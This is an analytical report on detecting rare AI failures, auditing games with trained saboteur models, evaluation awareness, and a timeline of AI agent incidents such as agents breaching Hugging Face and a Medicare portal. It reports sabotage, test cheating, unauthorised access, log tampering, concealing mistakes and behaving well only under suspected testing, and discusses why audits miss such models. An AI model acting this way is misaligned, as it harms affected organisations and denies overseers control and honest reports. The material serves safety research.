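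Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also start from a less safe variant of the model, but they blend it with the original in different proportions and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. The logarithm of that rate falls in a roughly straight line as the share of the original rises, so they measure the rate where compliance is common and extend the line to estimate it for the original alone. On Qwen 3 4B, this method needed up to 30 times fewer runs than direct sampling and did better than importance sampling.

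Two details make that comparison less decisive. First, Pernice and Aranguri scored the methods on how well they separated requests that the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 runs from requests that it never complied with. A method can separate the two groups well and still estimate the actual probabilities inaccurately. Second, their version of importance sampling drew directly from the unsafe variant, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues rely on.

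Researchers can estimate much smaller probabilities for some properties of a text. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, adapts physicists' techniques for simulating unlikely events. It uses 8 million generated texts to examine properties that should occur once in a hundred trillion. According to Angell and colleagues, the method builds a chain of samples that favours texts that a judge scores highly, and the experiments measured the readability of output from a small model trained on children's stories. Unlike readability, sabotage isn't easy to score by formula, and a judge that can't recognise it would steer the sampling towards the wrong texts.

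Some newer methods don't need an unsafe model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and regularly shift their effort towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) deals with rare inputs. Without access to the model's internals, it estimates how often prompts from a stated distribution would lead to a severe behaviour and describes the prompts responsible. According to the paper, a deployment simulation that OpenAI uses in its safety evaluations loses precision when events become rare enough.

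These methods could improve the estimates that go into Jones and colleagues' forecast, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests for its own technique. But they can't make up for kinds of input that the test leaves out. If a model attempts sabotage only when it believes the year is 2032, and the test inputs come from 2026, sampling its answers more efficiently will show only that it is honest on inputs from 2026.

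Another problem is that the unsafe variants in these experiments mostly comply with requests that the original model refuses. A schemer's sabotage has nothing to do with refusing requests, so removing its refusals may leave its sabotage as rare as before. The evaluator would then see no sabotage in the samples and estimate its probability as zero. The experiments also used single questions and answers. Angell and colleagues show how to write the formula for a long exchange but did not try it. In a long exchange, the ratios for every step multiply together, so a few samples could easily dominate the result.

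### Estimating the probability from inside the model

The Alignment Research Center's work on low probability estimation targets models like the one that waits for 2032. To catch that model by ordinary testing, an evaluator would have to write documents that convinced it the year was 2032. Changing the dates on old newspaper articles probably wouldn't be enough, because an intelligent model would notice that other details didn't fit.

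Hilton proposes making the evaluator's task easier by filling in uncertain details at random, such as the name of the president in 2032. A very small fraction of the resulting documents would then convince the model. Sampling might never produce one of them, but an estimator that examined the network might find, say, three internal units that each detect a different detail and together trigger the misbehaviour. It could then calculate how likely all three are to be active at once. In the example of one condition in 100,000 tasks, this would give a small but positive probability for inputs that sampling had missed.

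An audience member asked how anyone could find a suitable set of documents when the trigger might be something nobody had thought of. Hilton suggested randomising enough details that the range is likely to include the trigger. That is plausible if the trigger is a date, but it is harder to see what to randomise when the evaluator has no idea what the trigger is.

Experiments so far have used a much simpler problem. Hilton and Gabriel Wu fed random strings of word fragments to small language models with one to four layers, and estimated how often a model's top choice for the next fragment would be a particular one, such as "tree". The true probabilities, which they found using a billion runs, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model.

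The best tested method based on internals splits the model's final internal state on each run into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. A thousand runs yield a million artificial states, some of which may produce the rare output even if no real run did. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently. It did better than direct sampling but worse than importance sampling, which used the model's gradients to find inputs likely to produce the chosen fragment.

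The center has since turned to theory. It conjectures that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that uses the structure of the network can do at least as well for the same effort. Hilton calls this the matching sampling principle. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a simple type of network, without running any samples. The method is more efficient than sampling when the layers are wide. The result applies to networks with random weights, before any training. A hidden check for the year 2032 would come from training, so an estimator for real models would have to account for the structure that training creates.

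## Have audits before release caught models trained to sabotage?

An audit before release is a search for bad behaviour in a model that a company has not yet deployed. Researchers can test such an audit with an auditing game, in which they train some models to misbehave and give them to an auditor who doesn't know which models were trained this way. Anthropic ran an auditing game on its own audit in January 2026. The auditor caught all three models trained to sabotage, but none of them had learned to hide from an audit.

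### The January 2026 test

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had extra training on Anthropic's internal affairs so that it could recognise the company's work. They trained three saboteurs from this model, using examples of sabotaged work based on real internal requests. The saboteurs learned to delete data, break working code and give unhelpful answers, mainly on Anthropic's own jobs. The researchers used two benign models for comparison.

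| Model | Extra training | Did the automated agent flag it? | Auditor's estimate that it was a saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saboteur | Sabotaged coding jobs and answers to questions | No | Over 97% |
| Saboteur | Sabotaged coding jobs, plus invented documents giving a motive | No | Over 97% |
| Saboteur | Blatantly destructive coding jobs | Yes | Over 97% |
| Benign | Company knowledge only | No | Below 50% |
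| Benign | Documents based on Anthropic's written principles for Claude | No | Below 50% |

The audit began with an automated agent called Petri, which put the models into simulated situations and tried to provoke bad behaviour. It used about 700 starting instructions and produced about 2,100 transcripts, each with a summary and scores for several kinds of misconduct. A human auditor, Samuel Bowman, then had two hours to review the results and classify all five models. Bowman does the same job in Anthropic's real audits and co-wrote the study.

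Bowman classified all five correctly. Someone guessing at random would do that once in 32 tries, but Bowman had found several examples of open sabotage by each saboteur. In one, a simulated engineer asked the model to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The model emptied the lists of warning signs that the monitor searched for, then reported that it had fixed the service.

Three catches out of three is a small sample. An audit that caught only 37% of such models would catch three in a row about 5% of the time, so the result can't rule out a fairly high miss rate, even for saboteurs like these. Bowman also knew he was looking for saboteurs. An auditor who had just examined a dozen harmless models might be quicker to explain away a strange transcript.

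### Why the averages missed two saboteurs

Without Bowman, the audit would have caught only the blatantly destructive model. The agent's overall reports on the other two did not identify them as saboteurs, and their average scores for misconduct were no higher than those of the benign models. But the sabotage almost always showed up in the summaries and scores of individual transcripts, and some transcripts contained an outright statement that the model intended it.

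Averaging can easily hide evidence like this. Suppose the agent scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a harmless but erratic model averages 2.5 over 2,100 transcripts, with a standard deviation of 2. A saboteur behaves the same way except in ten transcripts, where it commits obvious sabotage and scores 10. Those ten raise its average by 10 × 7.5 / 2,100, or about 0.04. Two equally harmless models would typically differ by about 0.06 by chance, so nobody could identify the saboteur from its average. It would need about 35 such transcripts to raise its average by twice that chance difference.

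Someone who sorts the same transcripts by score finds the ten at the top of the list. Bowman did roughly this, reading a selection of the highest-scoring transcripts for each model. A score for bizarre behaviour was particularly useful because many of the incriminating transcripts ranked high on it. Jones and colleagues' forecasting method also uses only the highest scores.

The benign models also produced some high-scoring transcripts, so high scores alone were not enough to identify a saboteur. In the most notable case, a benign model gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. Bowman looked for more evidence against that model and could not substantiate any, so he rated it as suspicious but probably not a saboteur. The agent could sort the transcripts, but at that time a person had to judge whether the worst ones showed an erratic model or a hostile one.

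The averages failed partly because all five models were unusually erratic. The released version of Sonnet 4.5 scored much lower for misconduct than any of them, including the benign ones. Treutlein and colleagues say the automated agent would have identified all three saboteurs without help if the baseline had been as low as Sonnet 4.5's. A company auditing a well-behaved model may therefore find its averages more informative than they were here, as long as the sabotage isn't much rarer.

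### How far the result carries over to a real schemer

The auditing agent's job was easier partly because the sabotage had spread beyond its intended setting. The models also sabotaged some coding jobs unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the agent more chances to see it. Even so, the agent found examples of sabotage from models that blatantly sabotaged less than 1% of customers' coding tasks.

A rate just below 1% is still high for a patient schemer. The January test did not include a saboteur that acts on only one task in 10,000. Such a model would probably get through 2,100 ordinary tests without trying anything, though the agent's search for situations that provoke sabotage might expose it.

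The models also sometimes stated their plans in their private reasoning, or when the agent wrote the first words of an answer for them and let them continue. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that these statements may have appeared only because of how they trained the saboteurs. They don't think the audit's result depended on the statements, because the audit also found sabotage in the actions of all three models. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with planted behaviours for testing audit methods, treats this as a general problem, because models that confess freely are trivial to detect and poor substitutes for models that conceal their aims.

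All three saboteurs did something flagrant at least some of the time. A model that only worked slightly worse than it could would leave no flagrant transcript, so sorting by score wouldn't help. The average is the right measure for that kind of cumulative harm, as in the earlier example of 400 experiments, but Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their automated agents carry out such an investigation effectively. Even a complete record of the work may not be enough. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors scored an AUROC of only 0.59. This means they rated a sabotaged project as more suspicious than an honest one in about 59% of random pairings, compared with 50% for guessing.

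### Earlier auditing games

The January test followed several auditing games from 2025, some of which were harder in certain respects. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue high scores from the automated grader used in its training and never to admit doing so. They invented 52 mistakes that these graders supposedly make, such as rewarding any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught the model about all 52 but trained it to exploit only 47. When it also exploited the other five, they concluded that it was pursuing high scores in general and hadn't merely learned 47 habits.

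Four teams then investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective. One researcher on the fastest team found it in only 90 minutes. The successful teams all found the small part of the training data that described the graders' mistakes, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the data. A company auditing its own model has that access, but if a real model became a schemer through ordinary training, the data might contain no documents that explain its objective.

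Later in 2025, Anthropic tested automated agents on similar problems. An agent that investigated the same hidden objective found it in 13% of runs, and often failed because it stuck with an early theory. When many copies worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. A different agent, which held hundreds of conversations with each model, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. It produced many possibly worrying transcripts for a person to review, a division of labour that also worked in January 2026.

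Automated agents also make it easier to measure how good an audit is. A human team can play a given game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, but researchers can restart an agent as often as they like. Repeated runs on one model show how reliably an audit finds one fault, but not how many other kinds it would miss. *AuditBench* describes an earlier game in which auditors who could only question the models and read their answers failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

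### When models recognise a test

One of the January transcripts points to a more serious problem, that a saboteur may behave well because it suspects a test. A simulated employee pressed the saboteur to release another AI model outside the company without authorisation. In its reasoning, the saboteur mentioned its hidden goal of harming Anthropic and the security incident that obeying would cause. It also raised the possibility that this was a test, in which case refusing might earn trust and more freedom later. It refused, so an auditor who saw only its actions would have marked this as good behaviour.

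Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The earlier sample-size limits assumed that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real work, so they fail if it behaves well only when it recognises a test. A model may also behave worse in tests because it believes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, and OpenAI measured how this awareness developed during one experimental stage of training for OpenAI's o3 model. The share of alignment tests in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. They reported the rise in September 2025 and examined it further in March 2026. This stage rewarded the model for solving difficult tasks, came before any safety training, and did not include the alignment tests. The model never said it was in an alignment test when its abilities were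 being tested, so it hadn't simply learned to use the phrase everywhere.

Counting such statements gives only a lower limit on how often models recognise a test, because a model can recognise one without mentioning it. In an OpenAI test that gives the model a strong incentive to falsify records, the share of answers with reasoning about oversight or grading fell from 54.9% at the end of that training stage to 2.7% in the released o3, and the share with misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether later training had taught the model to behave well for good reasons or to stop mentioning the oversight it still had in mind.

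*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked models directly whether they could recognize tests, rather than relying on what they volunteer. It showed 12 models the same 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked questions such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. At 0.89, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave the test a higher rating in 89% of random pairings of a test with a real conversation. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. These figures measure how well models can spot a test when asked, and a model that can do so may not think about it otherwise. The results also rest on the assumption that the models answered honestly.

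A model with an AUROC of 0.89 would still misclassify many situations, but it wouldn't need to classify them all correctly in order to scheme. It could sabotage work only when it was nearly certain that the work was real. It would miss some opportunities, but that would matter little to a model that does hundreds of thousands of jobs.

In the newest measurements, Anthropic's investigators examine a model's internal activity during each audit transcript, and an AI judge scores the evidence that the model recognised a test and that this influenced an important choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports strong evidence in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic's system card, the report it publishes with a new model, gives almost no estimate of whether the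 awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

That omission makes the 43% hard to use. Discarding those transcripts would leave 57% of the tests, about 1,200 of 2,100, but it would be a mistake to treat them as a fair sample of the model's behavior. The situations that offer the best opportunity for sabotage probably also look most like a test, so the remaining transcripts may be the ones where the model had the least reason to misbehave.

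### How much does recognition change behaviour?

Telling a model that it is being tested can change its answers. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) asked 20 models about starting a war, and all 20 were less willing when the question mentioned that it was testing alignment. Many also changed what they based the decision on. For nine models, civilian victims replaced the chance of success as the most important factor.

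*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2, the companion to Mythos 5.2, was given a task it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. A company that used the 7% to predict Fable 5.2's behaviour in ordinary use would have underestimated the rate of cheating by a factor of about five. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one task with an unusually obvious hint.

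Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer. *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), an article in the Argentine news outlet Infobae, describes a study that OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published on 3 November. They compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real coding work. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, the models' reasoning included a statement that they were in a test. Yet all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

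This seems to be because the models often guessed wrongly what the test was for. When they correctly guessed that it measured respect for warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in their material, they tended to ignore the warnings and succeeded only 22.8% of the time. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately. Still, the study shows why an evaluator can't correct for awareness with a fixed discount. The size and even the direction of the error may depend on what the model thinks the evaluator wants, and a capable schemer would presumably be good at guessing that.

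Experiments that change a model's reasoning directly also give mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one in which adding or removing thoughts about a test changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which the same kind of change had little effect on the answers of openly available reasoning models. The models differ in ability and training, so both findings may be right. But the second gives little reassurance to an auditor of a newest-generation model, because Fable 5.1 and 5.2 responded so differently to the same sentence.

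At least one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

### Can a clean audit show that a model isn't scheming?

Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* argues that auditors who look only at behaviour might find very strong evidence that a model is scheming, but not that it isn't. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is a schemer, and wants an audit that stops 95% of schemers and no more than 10% of honest models. An honest model would then pass 90% of the time and a schemer 5% of the time, so a pass would be 18 times as likely from an honest model (a Bayes factor of 18). A pass would reduce the chance that the model was a schemer from 20% to about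 1.4%.

The author rounds the required factor to 20 and thinks a behavioural audit might achieve a factor of 2, which would lower the 20% only to 11%.

The factor depends mostly on how many schemers the audit would miss. If honest models always pass, it equals 1 divided by the miss rate, so an audit that misses half of all schemers has a factor of 2, and one that misses one in twenty has a factor of 20. Catching saboteurs that don't hide may therefore be only weak evidence that an audit would catch most schemers. Suppose one schemer in ten would act as openly as Anthropic's three saboteurs and the other nine would behave well throughout. An audit that caught all the open schemers and no others would miss 90% of schemers, and a clean result would lower the 20% only to 18%.

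Redwood Research gives several reasons to expect a high miss rate. A schemer could hold back until it was sure the situation was real, or could attempt sabotage too rarely for the tests to detect it. The company might also have other good reasons to train the model on artificial situations like those in the audit, and that training could teach a schemer to recognise them.

Searching harder for bad behaviour doesn't necessarily help. Current models are easy to confuse, so with enough effort auditors can probably push an honest model into doing something terrible. They would then have to decide whether they had exposed a schemer or confused a harmless model. A company that wanted to release the model could conclude that it was harmless without clearly breaking its own rules.

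The best reply is that researchers can measure the miss rate. They could train saboteurs to conceal their aims and behave well when they suspect a test, then count how many the audit catches. If it caught 59 out of 59, they could be 95% confident that it would catch at least 95% of models of that kind, which is close to what Redwood Research's example requires. Treutlein and colleagues list a similar next step, using saboteurs that hide their aims or recognise tests. The の remaining doubt would be whether the trained saboteurs resemble a schemer that arose by accident. That doubt is serious, because 59 saboteurs trained with versions of the same recipe might share a weakness that a real schemer lacks.

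Auditors can examine more than behaviour. In the hidden-objective game, training data and internal activity both gave useful leads. Auditors can also suppress a model's internal signs of test awareness and see whether it behaves worse. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's result from doing this in February 2026. Some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, particularly going along with harmful instructions and misuse, while results on other tests changed little. This is some evidence that the model's good behaviour did not mostly depend on recognising that it was being tested. But suppression worked less well on awareness the model didn't put into words, which is the kind a careful schemer would depend on. By June 2026, Anthropic was describing test awareness in Mythos 5 as significant and not always verbalised.

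Another part of the reply is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, adversarial audits, monitoring during training and deployment, and simulations of deployment. A footnote in *the perilous state of frontier ai* reports that the simulations OpenAI described in June 2026 predicted how often behaviours occurred with a median error of a factor of 1.5, for behaviours as rare as about one case in 200,000. In principle, such simulations could detect a schemer that attempts sabotage once in 10,000 tasks, but only if the schemer took the simulation for real work and the graders recognised its attempts. Infobae reports that OpenAI warns that a model can recognise even a simulation built from real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers.

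Outsiders have begun to check how well such methods work. In November 2026, the AI research organisation Transluce announced a six-week project in which its staff would work inside OpenAI and examine how well the company's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

Redwood Research recommends doing audits but objects to relying on a clean result. An early schemer might be careless enough to fall for a simple trap, and catching it before release would be a great success. For a developer that is in a hurry but acting reasonably, Redwood suggests putting about three times as much effort into other control measures as into behavioural audits. That seems sensible on present evidence. The January test showed that a careful person with the right transcripts can catch an open saboteur, so it is worth checking for one before release.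 The test did not measure how likely the same audit would be to catch a saboteur that recognised it was being audited. A company that treats a clean result as proof of good intentions is assuming that likelihood is high.

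## How long have unauthorised actions by AI agents gone unnoticed?

In at least five incidents involving unauthorised actions by AI agents, both the date of the action and the date the developer discovered it are public. The gap ranged from nine days to nearly eight months. All five happened at OpenAI.

The table lists discovery and disclosure dates separately because a company may know about an incident for months before it tells anyone. An empty cell means no source gives the date.

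| Incident | Action | Discovery by the developer | Public disclosure | Days from action to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model uploads a file so that it can cite it | October 2025 | 25 May 2026 | 16 September 2026 | 206–236 |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations in misconfigured evaluations | From April 2026 | | 30 July 2026 | |
| OpenAI agents share a workbook through a public website | April 2026 | | 16 September 2026 | |
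| Incident at Google | May 2026 | | September 2026 | |
| OpenAI model uses an exposed access key | 15 May 2026 | 25 May 2026 | 16 September 2026 | 10 |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June 2026 | August 2026, by the 12th | By 24 September 2026 | 44–55 |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 (Hugging Face), 21 July 2026 (OpenAI) | 9 |
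| OpenAI model writes stray instructions into its own summaries | 18 July 2026 | 9 August 2026 | 16 September 2026 | 22 |
| OpenAI agent reaches an outside chatbot during training | 20 September 2026 | | By 25 September 2026 | |

The longest gap depends on combining dates from two news reports that appear to describe the same case. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates the file upload to October 2025, and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* dates the discovery to 25 May 2026. The dates for the access key and the stray instructions come from *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*, published by the Romanian news agency Mediafax.

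OpenAI knew about the upload and the access key for 114 days before it published either. Both were among six incident reports published with OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company admitted that it had often held cases back to report several together. It now aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, citing Axios. Complex cases have no fixed target and can take longer, particularly if they involve other organisations. The Medicare and Hugging Face incidents would probably both have counted as complex.

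The public dates give only an upper limit on how long Anthropic and Google were unaware of their incidents, because either company might have known within a day or only shortly before its public statement. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed its breaches on 30 July, at least three months after the first. Google confirmed its May incident in September.

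OpenAI disclosed the September incident much faster. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company stopped the affected training run and paused other work with its most capable models.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, on 11 July while taking a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI realised this nine days later, although its staff had seen related behaviour well before the attack.

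According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent first left a message for other agents on a shared internal system on 12 May. Around 26 May, about 46 days before the attack, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and noticed unauthorised internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised the alert that Raftari describes. Responders correctly traced it to agents in a hacking evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

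The agents then generated so much activity that the shared system failed on 4 July. After finding that agents had gained administrator control of the system, responders took it offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within hours. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

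Detection did not end the risk in any of these events. In June people noticed the behaviour and understood roughly what it was, but let it continue. In July they repaired the system, then gave the same kind of task to the same kind of model.

OpenAI didn't end the attack either. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI staff connected the intrusion to their own agents on 20 July, when they found that the agents had held credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

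### From the alert to the shutdown

An alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, a response delay of about five and a half hours. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, took control of a machine in OpenAI's infrastructure and created an administrator account.

OpenAI took longer to stop the model everywhere. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work using that family of research models, but it later found another version still in light use and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. A company that measures response delay only up to the first shutdown command would miss most of those ten days.

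OpenAI now wants its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, responders should pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the June alert also reached people in time and they let the run continue, so faster alerts will help only if the new rule changes how people respond.

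### The Medicare portal

The Medicare breach shows how long an agent's action can go unnoticed by both its developer and its victim. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published in Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. An internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending had failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), it got into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

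OpenAI learned of the breach in August and had documented it internally by the 12th, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. OpenAI did not know about it for the first 44 to 55 of those days, and knew for the remaining 29 to 40.

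The email went to an address for tips from the public, and nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours. The agency's security team confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent, and it was public by 24 September, when Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) appeared.

At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He called that a mistake. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent the email.

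OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because, after the Hugging Face attack, it began searching old training and evaluation runs for similar behaviour. If the agents had failed at Hugging Face without being noticed, OpenAI might still not know about the breach. The 44 to 55 days therefore depend mostly on when the search began, and are weak evidence of how quickly ordinary monitoring would have caught the agent.

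### Seven hundred agents, but not seven hundred independent attempts

About 1,200 agents used the main message board in the days around the Hugging Face attack, and about 700 of them joined in. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. They had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

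One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to reveal private data. Another agent repeated the result, and hundreds dropped other projects to join the attack. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them took part. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

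Treating these as 700 separate decisions would be a serious error. The agents were mostly identical, read the same messages and often took assignments from one another. Statisticians adjust for this kind of dependence with an effective sample size:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

ρ is the correlation between any two agents' outcomes. With a correlation of only 0.1, 700 agents provide about as much information as ten independent agents, and with a correlation of 0.5, about as much as two. Nobody has measured ρ for this attack. The 90% participation rate comes from agents that could see their peers joining in, so it doesn't measure how often a lone agent would attack.

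The same problem affects detection. With an independent 1% chance of noticing each of the 700 agents during the attack, OpenAI would have missed all of them less than 0.1% of the time. A shared blind spot explains the failure much better. OpenAI says its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on employees' use of coding agents, not on research runs like these.

Working together also made the agents more capable. METR believes they reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents with little time left volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chances of passing, so the others could learn from the result.

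On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the shared system. Shutting down the first model would not have removed that material.

Many agents were involved, but METR's search of the transcripts found none that warned a human. In only three to six transcripts did an agent consider doing so. At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part.

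### What the agents were trying to do

METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test would be scored. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They had already worked out the answers by other means, but wrongly believed that OpenAI would use an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way.

METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' work. When each agent could be assigned only one main motive, about 60% were classed under the scorer and 30% under solutions. METR did not check these labels closely and thinks the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for answers, but in both accounts the agents were trying to pass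 the test.

OpenAI's figures support the idea that impossible tasks drove much of this. The evaluation had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Of the tasks discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198.

The agents often recognised that they were acting outside their instructions, and some tampered with the records of their own actions. METR found altered records in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them from small tests. But the agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, and they seldom wrote about hiding from people. This is evidence of determined cheating, but falls well short of showing that the agents were scheming.

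That conclusion is weaker because the transcripts were so long that METR had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators.

Other incidents did involve hiding things from people. During training, the summaries that some copies of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote to continue long tasks included instructions to conceal mistakes from the user. Mediafax reports that OpenAI found such instructions in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored, compared with 0.27% for the later GPT-6 Astra. In one example, an agent that couldn't find some historical data proposed inventing plausible values and admitting it only if the user asked. A model can deceive someone to cover up a failure without any larger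 aim, so these cases don't establish scheming either.

### Incidents that nobody has found

The table includes only incidents that somebody has discovered. This makes delays look shorter than they are, because the slowest discoveries have not happened yet. Suppose that incidents occurred evenly over the past 300 days, that the chance of discovering each one is the same every day, and that discovery takes 300 days on average. Developers would have found only 37% of them so far, with an average delay of about 85 days. Incidents that leave no trace would never be included in the average.

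The number of known cases also depends on how thoroughly each company has searched. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It is spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age, and the review goes back only to November 2025. A company that searched less would report fewer incidents, even if its agents behaved no better. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites, but how reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly it searched.

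Nobody can calculate a rate of misbehaviour from these incidents either. OpenAI warns that its six reports describe individual cases and do not measure how often its models misbehave. To estimate that rate, an outsider would need to know how many runs the company examined, how it chose them, and how often its reviewers miss incidents.

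## Which figures should a control evaluation report?

A control evaluator knows how many attempts the saboteur made and how each one ended, so they can publish figures that can't be calculated from known incidents alone. Which figures matter depends on the kind of harm.

### Matching the figure to the harm

| Kind of harm | Figure to report | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success completes it, as with a leak | Success before detection | s/(s + c) × [1 − (1 − s − c)^k] | 17%, if s is 2%, c is 10% and k is 50 |
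| Many steps must all work, as with an escape | Chance that every step succeeds unseen | Multiply the chances for the separate steps | 1.5%, if 20 steps each have a 90% chance of working and a 90% chance of staying unseen |
| Small acts add up, as with slightly poor research | Total damage before discovery | Damage per act × number of acts before discovery | 114 percentage points, if each of 57 experiments loses two |
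| Any harm, if failures cost the saboteur nothing | Pass@k | 1 − (1 − s)^k | 64%, if s is 2% and k is 50 |

The number of acts before discovery depends on how subtle the saboteur is. In the example where a model lowers the score of each of 400 experiments by two percentage points, honest scores have a standard deviation of about five points, so the average of n experiments has a standard deviation of 5/√n points. If the company investigates once the average is three of these standard deviations below the expected score, it will typically do so after about 57 experiments, with 114 points lost in total.

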